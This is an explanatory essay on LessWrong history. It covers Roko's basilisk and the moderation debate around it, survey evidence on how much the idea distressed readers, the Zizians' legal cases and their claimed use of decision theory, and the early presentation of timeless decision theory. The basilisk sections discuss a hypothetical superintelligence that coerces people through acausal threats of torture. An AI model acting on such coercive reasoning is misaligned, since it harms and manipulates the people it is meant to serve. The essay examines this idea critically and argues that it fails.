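Yudkowsky's 2010 comment is the best evidence that he took some danger seriously. Under Bensinger's post, a commenter called V_V collected the sentences from it in which Yudkowsky sounded most alarmed, and concluded that he had been genuinely scared and had thought somebody could at least develop the argument into a correct one. Yudkowsky's question to the critic later that year also suggests that he and several other members took some danger seriously.

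V_V went further and argued that Yudkowsky was committed to Roko's conclusion because he already accepted its main premises, including that the AI would be roughly utilitarian and follow an acausal decision theory. Bensinger replied that the institute had not endorsed a utilitarian AI, and that an agent that can bind itself to carrying out acausal threats should also be able to bind itself to ignoring them. Yudkowsky had made the second point in the 2010 comment, so V_V's argument doesn't show that he believed Roko.

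Yudkowsky wrote his fuller explanation in 2014, four years later and after the episode had embarrassed him. That is a reason for caution, but readers can compare parts of it with his 2010 comment. He said in 2014 that he had immediately dismissed Roko's claim about CEV and was reacting to a whole class of similar ideas. The 2010 comment is consistent with this, since he doesn't mention CEV outside the lines he quotes from Roko. He writes about superintelligences and "distant blackmailers" in general, and he expects a friendly AI to work against them.

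The two accounts don't fully match. In 2014 he described the danger as an unknown variant that might work. In 2010 he wrote as if thinking about blackmailers in enough detail would give them a motive, and mainly doubted that anyone knew enough to do it. He most likely thought that acausal blackmail was possible in principle, rejected Roko's version of it, and believed people probably knew too little to become victims. That belief is stranger than what most outsiders believe, but it is very different from expecting a benevolent machine to torture people who don't donate.

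Nobody can work out from the deletion itself how likely he thought the danger was. Let *p* be the probability that the post, or some variant of it, could harm readers, *H* the size of that harm, and *b* the benefit of leaving the post up. Ignoring any cost of the deletion itself, a moderator should delete it if

p × H > b

Yudkowsky put the benefit, *b*, at zero, so any probability above zero was enough to justify deleting the post. He wrote that, because there was no benefit, the idea's "probability of being true was irrelevant". His decision would therefore have been the same at either of the probabilities others mentioned when discussing his view. Under Bensinger's post, one commenter guessed that Yudkowsky gave some viable version of the argument a 10% chance. Bensinger said he would be greatly surprised if Yudkowsky gave even 5% to a realistic quick fix that made it work on humans.

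V_V's better objection was that *b* was not zero. LessWrong was a forum for discussing AI safety, and Roko claimed to have found a flaw in a proposed AI. By discussing it, members could either refute the claim or abandon the design. Bensinger answered that if the danger was real, it should be discussed privately at first, and if the argument was harmless, it was too weak to be important. V_V replied that Roko had no private way to reach everyone who might build such a machine, and no reason to trust the institute to handle the problem alone.

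Yudkowsky's anger would make sense whether or not the argument was correct. People would be furious with a man who handed out sweets he believed were poisoned, even if they were sure the sweets were harmless. Bensinger thought this outrage had influenced the ban more than any fear that a variant of the argument would work. But as another commenter pointed out, anger at Roko explains a reprimand better than it explains a years-long ban on the whole subject. A general policy against spreading possibly harmful ideas explains the length of the ban better, and LessWrong's wiki gives that reason too.

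One member complained that Yudkowsky's explanations varied between protecting readers from distress and denying superintelligences a motive. Both reasons appear in the 2010 comment, so he seems mainly to have changed which one he emphasized.

### How the ban changed beliefs

An outsider who knew only that Yudkowsky had banned the subject had some reason to think he believed the argument. How strong a reason depends on how often people ban ideas they don't believe. Suppose she starts with even odds, and thinks a forum leader would ban the argument 90% of the time if he believed it and 10% of the time if he didn't. After learning of the ban, she should be 90% confident that Yudkowsky believed it. If she also knew that he removed possibly harmful ideas as a general policy, she might raise the 10% to 60%, and the ban should then make her only 60% confident.

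Most outsiders didn't know about the policy, and the ban also hid evidence against their conclusion, because the deleted discussion included members' objections to the argument. Afterwards, members who thought Roko was wrong couldn't explain why on LessWrong, so a newcomer who searched for the basilisk found RationalWiki's version and no reply from the people it described. The article's editors could get things wrong without being malicious, because they were reconstructing a dense argument while the people who knew it best were forbidden to discuss it.

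The term "information hazard" may have added to the confusion. The Conversation defines it as a risk from spreading true information, and reports that Yudkowsky considered the thought experiment one. A reader who takes this literally will conclude that he thought the argument was true. But on Reddit he wrote about "potential" information hazards, meaning ideas that he hadn't shown to be either dangerous or safe.

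The ban distorted discussion among members too. One member pointed out that anyone who thought it right to suppress the idea would also think it wrong to explain the danger in public, so critics of the ban were hearing an incomplete case and should have allowed for reasons they hadn't heard. This is a fair point, but without a public explanation, other members couldn't assess the danger. Some drew the same inference as outsiders. One argued that because moderators had intervened so forcefully, the basilisk must matter more to LessWrong's leaders than other problems on the site.

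Almost nobody seems to have counted how many people believed in the basilisk. When members argued in 2010 about how people had reacted, one suggested taking a poll. Gwern, a well-known LessWrong member, later estimated informally that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders who knew none of them were so sure who was affected. The wiki's editors say that outside reports of widespread belief cited no evidence except the moderation.

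### Does suppression always backfire?

Writers often cite the basilisk as an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. The effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Roko's post was a long argument about charitable giving, quantum lotteries and CEV, and without the ban it would probably have interested few people outside the forum. It later inspired magazine articles, a webcomic joke and a play in Washington.

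One failed deletion doesn't show that censorship always fails, because people seldom hear about the attempts that succeed. If moderators delete 100 posts and only one becomes famous, an outsider who knows only about that one will think deletion always fails. A commenter called Houshalter made this argument under Bensinger's post and suggested that suppression might work 99% of the time.

Houshalter's examples came from Reddit, whose software LessWrong had adapted. Moderators there can remove a comment without telling its author, who still sees it. Houshalter said an automatic filter on one large technology forum removed posts about the car company Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Another commenter mentioned a user who took three years to discover that nobody else could see his posts. A sceptic replied that extreme cases are weak evidence of what usually happens. Since these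 removals were all eventually discovered, they show that quiet removal can work for a long time, but not how often it works permanently. Houshalter went too far in concluding that the Streisand effect is false.

Yudkowsky's deletion differed from these in almost every way that could affect the result. Members had already read and discussed the post. He announced the danger in capital letters, explained his alarm to people who hadn't read it, and kept deleting later mentions on a forum where many members enjoyed arguing about rules. LessWrong's wiki editors quote advice from a paper on information hazards that the best response is often "no response", but they also warn against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident.

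Yudkowsky later wished he had sent Roko a private message. That might have worked better, since Roko said he would have agreed, but the message would have had to reach him early. Even after a quiet removal, people who had read the post could still have copied it or asked where it had gone.

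## What evidence is there that the ideas distressed people?

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for deleting Roko's post was that it gave people nightmares. The strength of this reason depends on how many readers the post upset and how badly, not on whether the basilisk argument is sound. A bad argument can give people nightmares as easily as a good one.

### What kind of hazard would it be?

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies the ways knowledge can do harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sets false information aside because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious, such as persuading them that a carcinogenic drug is safe. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a post meant to clear up misconceptions about the term, also limits it to true information.

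Distress comes under what Bostrom calls a psychological reaction hazard, where information makes the person who receives it sad, disappointed or otherwise psychologically worse off. His example is a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter with the news arrives too late, she dies in peace. An evocation hazard comes from how a subject is described, because a vivid description can cause mental states that a dry one would not. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an idea, even if it is already public. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because people infer that it must be valuable.

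If Roko's argument were sound, it would also resemble Bostrom's example of blackmail, which can't begin until the target learns that the blackmailer has damaging information about her. But the argument fails, and a false argument that frightens people doesn't fit his definition of an information hazard well.

Roko's argument fits one part of Bostrom's typology fairly well, the ideological hazard, in which true information harms someone because of what they already believe. Bostrom imagines Bob, who believes that a certain scripture is literally true and will do whatever it commands. Bob is harmed when he learns, correctly, that it tells people to drink sea water. Similarly, it is true that Roko drew a terrible conclusion from premises that were popular on LessWrong, and a reader committed to those premises could be hurt by learning this.

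Bob is harmed by acting on a bad belief, which is different from being distressed. A person can accept an argument calmly or be frightened by one she rejects. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a former advocacy director of MIRI said in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously, which is evidence of belief but not of distress. Bensinger writes in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* that LessWrong members didn't generally accept Roko's arguments, but that doesn't show how many found them distressing.

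### Roko's regret and a stranger's nightmares

Roko gave the most direct testimony. In December 2010, about five months after the deletion, he returned to LessWrong and commented in the thread *Best career models for doing research?*. He wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas", and said he also wished he had never found the link that introduced him to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits.

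This is a first-hand statement about one person, and its meaning is less clear than people who quote it tend to assume. Roko regretted a whole set of ideas, of which the basilisk was only one. He also wrote of "potential self-harm", multiplied by a small probability, which sounds more like the punishment he thought he had risked than anxiety he was suffering. Another member told him that he was already harming himself by worrying, and quoted Seneca's remark that people suffer more in opinion than in reality. Roko's comment shows that he took the danger seriously and was unhappy to know about it, but he didn't describe symptoms or say how long they lasted.

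Roko reported the nightmares second-hand, attributing them to a colleague who wished to remain anonymous. The colleague had them before Roko's post appeared, so the post can't have caused them. RationalWiki's editors say that people at the institute were already discussing something like the basilisk by July 2010.

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in his deletion notice, which the same editors reproduce, writing that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He was in a position to hear from them, but he gave no number and no details. He also wrote this within about four hours of the post's appearance, too soon for anyone to know whether the damage would last.

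Later writers made these reports more dramatic. The Slate article, as West Coast Stat Views reproduces it in a passage by Carl Brown, reports Yudkowsky as saying that Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown". The article may combine Roko's one anonymous colleague with the readers mentioned in the deletion notice, which gave no number. In a 2025 IFLScience article also called *Roko's basilisk*, James Felton attributed the sentence about nightmares to Yudkowsky, who was only quoting it. Treating these articles as separate evidence would count the same person several times.

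RationalWiki's editors have better evidence, because distressed people wrote to them. LessWrong readers began emailing for help soon after RationalWiki first mentioned the basilisk, since almost nowhere else discussed it. The editor who started the separate article later wrote that these readers were obsessing over an idea they knew to be silly, and that he couldn't keep up with them by individual email. He had received no more such emails since, and didn't say how many there had been. RationalWiki is hostile to LessWrong, and the story makes the ban look bad, but its editors would hardly have written an advice section for worried readers if they had invented the problem.

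Some of the fear may have come from the ban. A member who had discussed the underlying ideas with Roko before the post thought the deletion had caused more "freak-out" than anyone had anticipated. The deletion also removed the counterarguments, so frightened readers could see that the moderators were alarmed but couldn't see why other members weren't.

Some later summaries instead describe the reports of panic as exaggerated or inconsequential. That is a fair description of Slate's version, which is stronger than anything Roko or Yudkowsky wrote at the time. It fits the emails less well, and nobody can dismiss reports as inconsequential without some idea of how many people were affected.

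### A survey with 1,606 answers

The closest thing to a count comes from a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and people who had moved on to related sites. It included a question about whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. According to RationalWiki, 142 people said yes, 189 said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 said no. About 21% had felt some anxiety, however briefly.

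The editors warn that the respondents were self-selected, but still take the result as a sign of "non-negligible ongoing concern". The question covered anxiety at any time, so it can't show that the concern is ongoing. On the question about current worry, 29 people answered yes and another 60 answered yes but only because they worried about everything, together 5.5% of those who answered.

Another question asked for the longest time anyone had spent worrying:

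| Longest spell of worry | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week | 12 | 0.8% |
| A month or longer | 13 | 0.9% |

Of the 804 survey respondents who had worried, about 88% did so for no more than an hour, and the other 93 worried for a day or longer. The survey's organiser gave the first figure as 93.8%, but that percentage is of everyone who answered, including those who never worried.

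The answers also depended heavily on wording. At least 473 people reported a few seconds or more of worry but no anxiety, so many of them must have meant very little by "worry". Joke answers could make up a good part of the 13 at the other end of the table. To catch people who falsely claimed to have read everything, the organiser included an invented story, and seven respondents said they had read all of it. He later regretted not putting an absurd control question in the basilisk section, such as whether people believed Barack Obama was a hippopotamus.

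Fewer people believed Roko's argument than felt anxious about it. Only 75 people, about 5%, said the argument was correct, and eight of them had said earlier that they didn't know what it was. Another 339 thought it was correct but didn't think its conclusions applied. So at least 256 of the 331 people who had felt anxious didn't fully agree with Roko, which fits the emails from readers who thought the idea was silly.

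The survey could have missed the people who suffered most. Anyone who left LessWrong in 2010 to escape the subject was unlikely to answer questions about it six years later, and anyone still afraid might have skipped that section. Eight people refused to say whether they had heard of the basilisk but answered the next section.

### The medical literature

A search for "Roko's basilisk" in PubMed, a database of medical and biological research, returned nine papers. None was recognisably a case report or a study of people distressed by the argument. One, *Blessed by the algorithm*, is about religious language in tweets about algorithms. The search could have missed a case that a psychiatrist described without using the name.

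Research on scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of having done wrong or of being punished for it, is the most likely place to find a description of this distress. Clinicians often treat scrupulosity as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. A scrupulous believer may confess the same sin repeatedly and never feel forgiven. The basilisk has the same elements: a duty that nobody can fully meet, a judge who knows what people were thinking, and a punishment for falling short. RationalWiki's editors tell worried readers that therapists, especially on university campuses, have probably dealt with scrupulosity before.

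Some altruists felt guilty before Roko published his basilisk post. The day before, he had published another about how altruists could give everything they had to the cause without feeling guilty about neglecting their families. He wrote that some donors' partners had threatened to leave them for giving away too much. For readers who already felt that no donation was large enough, the basilisk added the threat of punishment to their sense of failure.

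The 2016 survey gives this explanation some support. Autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but the increase was much larger for people with anxiety disorders and especially for people with OCD. Slate therefore seems to have picked the wrong condition in its remark about a "referendum on autism". The survey relied on self-reported health information, and the correlation can't show whether the argument made anyone ill or only worried people who were already anxious.

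### Why a refuted argument can still frighten

A reader who has seen the objections may still think they could all be mistaken. Her expected loss is the probability of the punishment multiplied by its harm. If she imagines a billion years of torture and gives it a one-in-a-billion chance, her expected loss is one year of torture, which is enough to worry about. A good objection might persuade her that the probability is a thousand times smaller, which would reduce the expected loss to about nine hours. But if she then imagines a trillion years of torture, the expected loss is one year again.

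Objections can't stop this, because they reduce *p* without making it zero, and nothing limits *H*. LessWrong members were unusually exposed to it because Yudkowsky had taught them that zero is not a probability and that they should "shut up and multiply" even when the result feels wrong. RationalWiki's editors think people handle tiny probabilities very badly and keep treating them as worth tracking. A vivid story makes this worse. One LessWrong member described reading the sermon on hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* and feeling that hell had become more likely, though he knew a novel was no evidence for it.

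The usual reply to a reader worried by Roko's argument is that she also has to count the rival AIs that would punish her for obeying Roko's. RationalWiki's editors conclude that she knows no more about the motives of future AIs after reading the argument than she did before. This is the best answer for anyone who wants to keep multiplying probabilities by stakes, though an anxious reader can always suspect that the risks of obeying and disobeying don't quite cancel.

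She could also put a limit on *H*. If she treats no outcome as worse than 10,000 years of torture, a one-in-a-billion chance of that outcome counts the same as about five minutes of torture. But she would then have to say that a million years would be no worse than 10,000, which many people can't accept. Or she could ignore probabilities that are too small for anyone to estimate. LessWrong members have discussed a cut-off of about one in a thousand for guesses. That cut-off wouldn't stop her from paying $1 for a lottery ticket with a one-in-10,000 chance of a million dollars, because she can calculate those odds, and the ticket is worth $100 on average.

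Other replies address the guilt. The novelist Charles Stross pointed out that if a superintelligence develops through repeated improvements to a much simpler program, people alive today will have only a remote part in creating it. He compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children. A person can also refuse all such threats as a policy, which removes the motive for making them.

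Refusing is harder for someone who is frightened, because she may doubt that she would hold out, and in Roko's story even her doubts count against her. *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* opens with a warning that the post may be seriously distressing, and adds that reading on despite anxiety "risks instantiating its object". The warning was presumably meant kindly, but its message to an anxious person is that her anxiety is itself dangerous, which makes it a fair example of Bostrom's evocation hazard.

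More argument may not help a distressed reader. People with OCD often find that reassurance works briefly and then they need more of it, and the readers who wrote to RationalWiki had already concluded that the idea was silly. RationalWiki's editors suggest that they talk to other people in real life, "though possibly not philosophers", about subjects unrelated to LessWrong, and see a therapist if the fear persists. One LessWrong member jokingly proposed shouting insults at every conceivable supernatural or superintelligent being and noting that nothing happens. This resembles exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear until they fear it less.

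### What would settle it?

To find out how common the distress is, researchers would need a random sample from a defined group, such as everyone with a LessWrong account, including people who have stopped visiting. They would measure anxiety and obsessive symptoms with standard questionnaires, and ask about the basilisk alongside hell, nuclear war and an absurd idea that nobody fears. Clinicians would then interview everyone who reported more than a few days of worry. If about 1% of readers suffer lasting distress, roughly 1,500 responses would be enough to estimate that share to within half a percentage point.

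To show that the argument caused the distress, researchers would have to question people before they came across it and again some weeks later. They could also randomly assign consenting adults to read the argument alone, the argument with its refutation, or an unrelated frightening story. An ethics committee would probably insist on excluding people with OCD or severe anxiety, the people most likely to be hurt, so such an experiment would tend to underestimate the harm.

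## What part did decision theory play in the beliefs of the Zizians?

The Zizians are a small group around the blogger Ziz LaSota, who came from the same San Francisco Bay Area circles as LessWrong and MIRI. Since 2022, American authorities have linked six deaths to the group. Some accounts trace its outlook to timeless decision theory, and critics say its members read such theories as a rule never to surrender, whatever the consequences.

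Outsiders coined the name "Zizians". LaSota's lawyers told a court that she rejects it and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to the Associated Press' *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group* (2026). The federal indictment lists her as Jack LaSota. She is a transgender woman, and the judge uses female pronouns for her.

### The deaths and the charges

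The first death followed a dispute with a landlord, Curtis Lind. Several of the group lived in converted box trucks on his lot in Vallejo, California. Prosecutors say three of them were facing eviction when they attacked him in November 2022, according to Courthouse News. Lind survived a shattered skull and a samurai sword through his torso, and he shot and killed one of the three, Emma Borhanian.

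Six weeks later, on New Year's Eve, someone shot Rita and Richard Zajko at their home in Pennsylvania. Their daughter Michelle had joined LaSota's circle that year. In January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack. Three days later, US Border Patrol agent David Maland and group member Ophelia Bauckholt (Felix in court records) died in a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont.

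| Death | Who faces charges | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, November 2022 | Suri Dao and Alex Leatham, over the attack on Lind | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Rita and Richard Zajko, December 2022 | Michelle Zajko, for murder, burglary and conspiracy | Charged in June 2026; she denies killing them |
| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder, for murder | Awaiting trial |
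| David Maland, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, for murder | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |
| Ophelia Bauckholt, January 2025 | Nobody, as far as news reports show; border agents shot her | |

In February 2026, seven people with ties to the group were in jail and none of their cases had gone to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. News organisations had reported no conviction for any of the deaths by late November.

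The case against Zajko is circumstantial, and the district attorney said he had no "smoking gun". PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged* (2026) reports that investigators matched two shell casings from the house to a gun also fired at her home in Vermont. They also say they found a list of mistakes she had made, including leaving the casings behind. According to Ramer's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

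The two sides in the Vermont case disagree about what led to the shooting. Prosecutors say Youngblut got out of the car and fired without warning. Her lawyer says the agents already knew that Bauckholt, a German citizen, had a valid visa. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) quotes his account that the agents decided, more than half an hour after the stop, to remove the pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling". The court held its first hearing in over a year on 28 September 2026, according to *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026).

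LaSota faces no charge over any of the killings. Federal prosecutors accuse her of possessing guns and ammunition while she was a fugitive, and she has pleaded not guilty. When Maryland police arrested her in February 2025, they say, she had a .50-calibre rifle, a handgun and about 470 rounds. Courts in California and Pennsylvania had issued warrants after she missed hearings, according to the judge's opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Zizians and the Second Amendment* (2026). In the Pennsylvania case, she is accused of obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths.

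At a hearing on 12 November 2026, LaSota asked to dismiss her lawyer and represent herself. Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*, relays The Baltimore Banner's report of that hearing and confirms that nobody has charged her with the killings. Ngo, in *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*, reports that the judge granted her request on 17 November and, a week later, refused to release her. These two decisions are less well confirmed than the hearing because Ngo's outlet, The Post Millennial, is partisan and openly hostile to the group.

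### LaSota on timeless decision theory

LaSota was more hesitant about the theory than her critics' summaries suggest. In *Net Negative*, she recalls a 2016 workshop on AI safety strategy run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation close to MIRI that teaches reasoning skills. She told someone she calls Person A that she feared her efforts would do more harm than good, and Person A said they expected so too. LaSota then predicted that if at least two thirds of a small panel agreed, she would leave AI safety and the rationalist community permanently.

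She also considered killing herself if that happened. But she thought she might be "timelessly obligated" not to, because judges who cared about her might otherwise avoid giving the correct verdict.

LaSota applies TDT competently here. The vote would be over by the time she had to act, but it would depend on the judges' forecast of her choice, much as the hitchhiker's rescue depends on the driver's forecast. In this case the theory gave her a reason to stay alive, though she adds that she didn't really believe in applying it between humans.

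In another passage she reasons similarly without naming the theory. She wanted the panel to spend at least one full day evaluating her. She didn't demand a week, because she imagined many other "determined clever fools" in her position and thought the judges couldn't spare a week for each. She was choosing a rule for everyone like her, which is how a TDT agent thinks about its copies.

She was offering to yield, by abandoning what she saw as her life's purpose if other people told her to. She was less accommodating by temperament, and writes that she "categorically never made promises", that she refused to swear an oath against harming the world, and that she would not give up her capacity to be extreme. She reconstructed this later from what she calls old, frayed memories, so *Net Negative* is better evidence of how she understood the theory than of what other people said to her.

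### From refusing blackmail to never surrendering

The claim that the group had a rule against surrender comes from a critic who writes under the pseudonym Mojave. In *The Zizians*, a warning to AI safety researchers, Mojave calls functional decision theory the theoretical basis of the group's conduct. The essay describes a protest in 2019 and mentions none of the deaths, so Mojave apparently wrote it before they happened and was not trying to explain them.

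According to Mojave, Zizians think it is never valid to surrender, because giving in is a strategy that invites coercion and fighting bitterly makes coercion not worth attempting. Members used the phrases "nosell" and "collapse the timeline" for this approach. The second phrase presumably refers to the idea that an FDT agent who refuses a blackmailer who predicts her ensures that his threat never arrived.

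Mojave agrees that this reasoning is often valid, but objects that the group applied it to every conflict without considering who was stronger. Mojave warns that someone who can't do enough damage to make an opponent back down will end up in jail or dead.

The warning is sound, but an FDT agent applies the same test to a confrontation as to blackmail. Rather than comparing the two sides' strength, she asks whether the other side's decision to confront her depends on how it expects her to respond.

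With police, it mostly doesn't. Suppose that an arrest costs a woman 10 units if she goes quietly and 110 if she fights, because she may be hurt and will probably get a longer sentence. Let *a* be the chance that police try to arrest her if they expect her to go quietly, and *b* the chance if they expect a fight. Her expected costs are

Surrender: 10 × a

Fight: 110 × b

Fighting is the better policy only if *b* is less than one eleventh of *a*, so her reputation would have to prevent more than ten in every eleven arrests. If officers act on a warrant whether or not they expect a fight, *a* and *b* are equal, and fighting is eleven times as bad as surrendering. An FDT agent who knows this surrenders, as does a CDT agent.

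Police who expect resistance may also use more force. At the 2019 protest, LaSota and four others wore masks and black robes and occupied the venue of a CFAR reunion. Mojave says the police followed their procedure for a mass shooting and arrived with a SWAT team and a helicopter. The protesters screamed at the officers and turned out to be unarmed. Mojave speculates that the refusal to surrender probably played an important role. In Vermont, prosecutors say, Youngblut and Bauckholt first attracted attention because a hotel employee reported their black tactical clothing and what looked like a gun. In both cases, looking ready for a fight seems to have drawn police attention.

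If a court dropped charges whenever a defendant made her trial difficult, other defendants would copy her, so the state also has a policy of not giving in. That policy was well known long before LaSota started her blog. In the terms of Kokotajlo's commitment races, the state committed first. An agent who cares about results has to adapt to that, and FDT gives her no reason to act as if the state had not committed.

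Plea bargaining is a partial exception. A prosecutor may bring a weak charge because he expects the defendant to plead guilty to a lesser one, and might not bring it against someone who was sure to insist on a trial. An FDT agent could then have good reason to refuse a deal. LaSota has objected to plea deals for a different reason. According to the Associated Press' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026), she accused prosecutors of pressing her and two co-defendants to commit perjury by accepting deals.

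### Did the theory lead to the violence?

The crimes that prosecutors allege don't require an unusual decision theory. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) describes a complaint alleging that Snyder lay in wait for Lind and killed him to stop him from testifying. A CDT agent could plan that crime, since killing a witness prevents him from testifying. In Pennsylvania, the authorities describe a daughter who had fallen out with her parents over how she lived.

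The attack on Lind in 2022 and the shootout in Vermont look more like refusals to surrender, if the prosecutors' accounts are right. But people who know nothing of decision theory have also attacked landlords and police officers. Showing that FDT contributed would require evidence that the people involved reasoned from it at the time, such as messages, diaries or testimony. The trials may produce such evidence. So far, the Associated Press' summaries list the group's radical beliefs as veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence, without mentioning decision theory. Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* (2025) describes a "vegan Sith" ideology, named after the villains of *Star Wars*.

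The defendants' behaviour since their arrests is hard to interpret. In April 2025, The Independent reports, Leatham shouted "If I am killed in police custody, it was murder!" as officers tried to bring her before a judge. That resembles a refusal to surrender on principle, but she also accused the court of interfering with her hormone treatment, which would give her a reason to resist whatever decision theory she held. Ngo quotes LaSota as "willing to fight to the death" in jail, but LaSota was describing inmates who, she says, had cornered her and were trying to force her into prostitution. Many people would fight in that situation. LaSota has also defended herself in conventional ways, with her lawyers arguing that the gun law was unconstitutional and that police had searched the trucks without a warrant.

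Mojave spends much more of the essay on how LaSota gained influence over people than on decision theory. LaSota encouraged recruits to live on her boat and tried to separate them from partners, friends and relatives. Mojave quotes a blogger, Jay, who says LaSota tried to break up a happy marriage so that someone could spend more time trying to save the world. Many of the recruits were transgender women, and Mojave thinks those who had lost their families or homes were easier to recruit.

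LaSota also taught that each half of the brain is a separate person with a moral "core" that can never change. By Mojave's account, she thought about 5% of people had one good core and about one in 400 had two. She counted herself among those with two and told nearly every recruit that they had one. To convince people that they were two persons, she used a practice called unihemispheric sleep, in which an exhausted person tries to rest one half of the brain while a companion keeps the other awake. Tired and disoriented recruits had no way to check what LaSota told them about their own minds, which would have made it hard to argue with her about anything else, including when to surrender.

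LaSota's moral views could justify extreme acts under any decision theory. In *Net Negative* she calls meat-eaters "flesh-eating monsters" who have created hell on Earth. She recalls considering whether to help destroy the world before humans could spread that hell to other planets, but deciding to try to save it. Mojave quotes another passage, in which she worries about having killed four ants so she could shower before work. Mojave also reports that she favoured "Nuremberg Trials" for people who had eaten meat. Somebody who gives animals the same moral weight as humans will see every slaughterhouse as a massacre, and an ordinary calculation of expected utility may then seem to support violence. FDT is a method for pursuing goals, and LaSota had these goals before she read about it. She writes that she was already vegan when she found LessWrong through Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal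 suffering.

Decision theory may still have made the other beliefs more dangerous. Mojave defines the core as the part of a person that chooses a strategy, and the rest of her identity follows from that choice. This sounds much like an FDT agent and her policy. But an FDT agent who yields to a policeman concludes only that he could not be deterred. A Zizian who believed that her core was fixed might conclude that she had never been good, which would give her a reason to resist even when resistance couldn't deter anyone. This would explain how a conditional strategy became an absolute rule, although none of the accused has publicly described reasoning this way.

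The theory alone was clearly not enough to produce these beliefs. Mojave counted at least nine people who endorsed LaSota's ideas. More than 1,600 people answered the question about basilisk anxiety in the 2016 LessWrong survey, and most of them had probably come across TDT. Even if all nine had been among them, they would make up fewer than six in a thousand. The theory could still have had an effect, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. But an explanation has to include whatever distinguished these few people from everyone else who had read the same posts.

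Mojave holds LaSota responsible and calls her a "master manipulator". Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, has compared the group's beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. She had tried to keep LaSota out of a CFAR fellowship because of her behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled her. According to *Net Negative*, lecturers at CFAR's workshop said that most people who entered AI safety would probably make things worse, and participants in one exercise told each other why they were doomed. It also says that when LaSota was frightened that she would harm the world, Person A suggested that psychedelic drugs might help. These are serious criticisms of how the community treated a vulnerable person, but they concern its sense of impending catastrophe much more than its decision theory.

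After his arrest, Snyder dictated a statement to reporters, addressed to Yudkowsky, saying that he had once been Yudkowsky's follower but no longer was. Yudkowsky refused to read it because he thought committing a crime should not win anyone an audience. His reason is a modest application of the principle the Zizians are supposed to have followed. Refusing to read the statement couldn't undo Lind's death, but people who expect to be ignored have less reason to commit a crime for attention.

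## Why can a decision theory look harmless before publication, and how should it be presented?

TDT's formula contains nothing about superintelligence, torture or refusing to surrender. An author who checked it for danger in 2009 would have found a rule for making choices that somebody has copied or predicted, and some puzzles about boxes and chewing gum. Yet Roko built a threat on this kind of reasoning, and Mojave blames TDT's successor, FDT, for the Zizians' refusal to back down. How people first learned about the theory partly explains this.

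### From hints to a manuscript

Yudkowsky said he had a theory before he explained what it was. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which he wrote before he listed the theory's ingredients, he says that he had tried to explain it, realised he was starting a small book, and shelved the project. He adds that he wrote slowly, had more important books to finish, and would probably return to the theory only if a university would accept it as a PhD thesis.

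In August 2009 Wei Dai, who had given up hope of seeing TDT soon, published *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He also asked why Yudkowsky hadn't saved people a lot of guessing by saying earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty. By 25 August Yudkowsky had answered with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He summarised the theory in one sentence and again in three, then listed what he was leaving out, including worked examples and most of his argument. One reader preferred this to "vague 'I have a secret theory' teasing". Another, who had expected "something monumental and game-changing", wondered if that was all.

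Some readers found problems from the outline alone. In a comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, one describes a game for three AIs. Two follow TDT, and the player designs the third. The TDT agents see the third's program, and then Omega picks two of the three at random to play a prisoner's dilemma without knowing whom they face. Each gets 5 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

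Suppose the player submits a CDT agent, which always defects. A TDT agent is equally likely to face the other TDT agent or the CDT agent, so it expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 points from cooperating. If it defected, the other TDT agent would defect too, so it would get 1 point against either opponent. The TDT agents therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent gets 6 points whenever it plays, while a TDT agent in its place would get 5. Even a player who follows TDT should therefore submit a CDT agent.

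Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for simpler problems, where the other party responds only to what the agent chooses, whereas here the TDT agents respond to how the third agent decides. He still found the dilemma interesting, and said he didn't know who "acts first" when such agents negotiate. On 4 February 2010 another post, *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, criticised the theory based on the same outline. Of the other members, one complained that he understood TDT intuitively but didn't have enough detail to look for flaws, and another called it vaporware.

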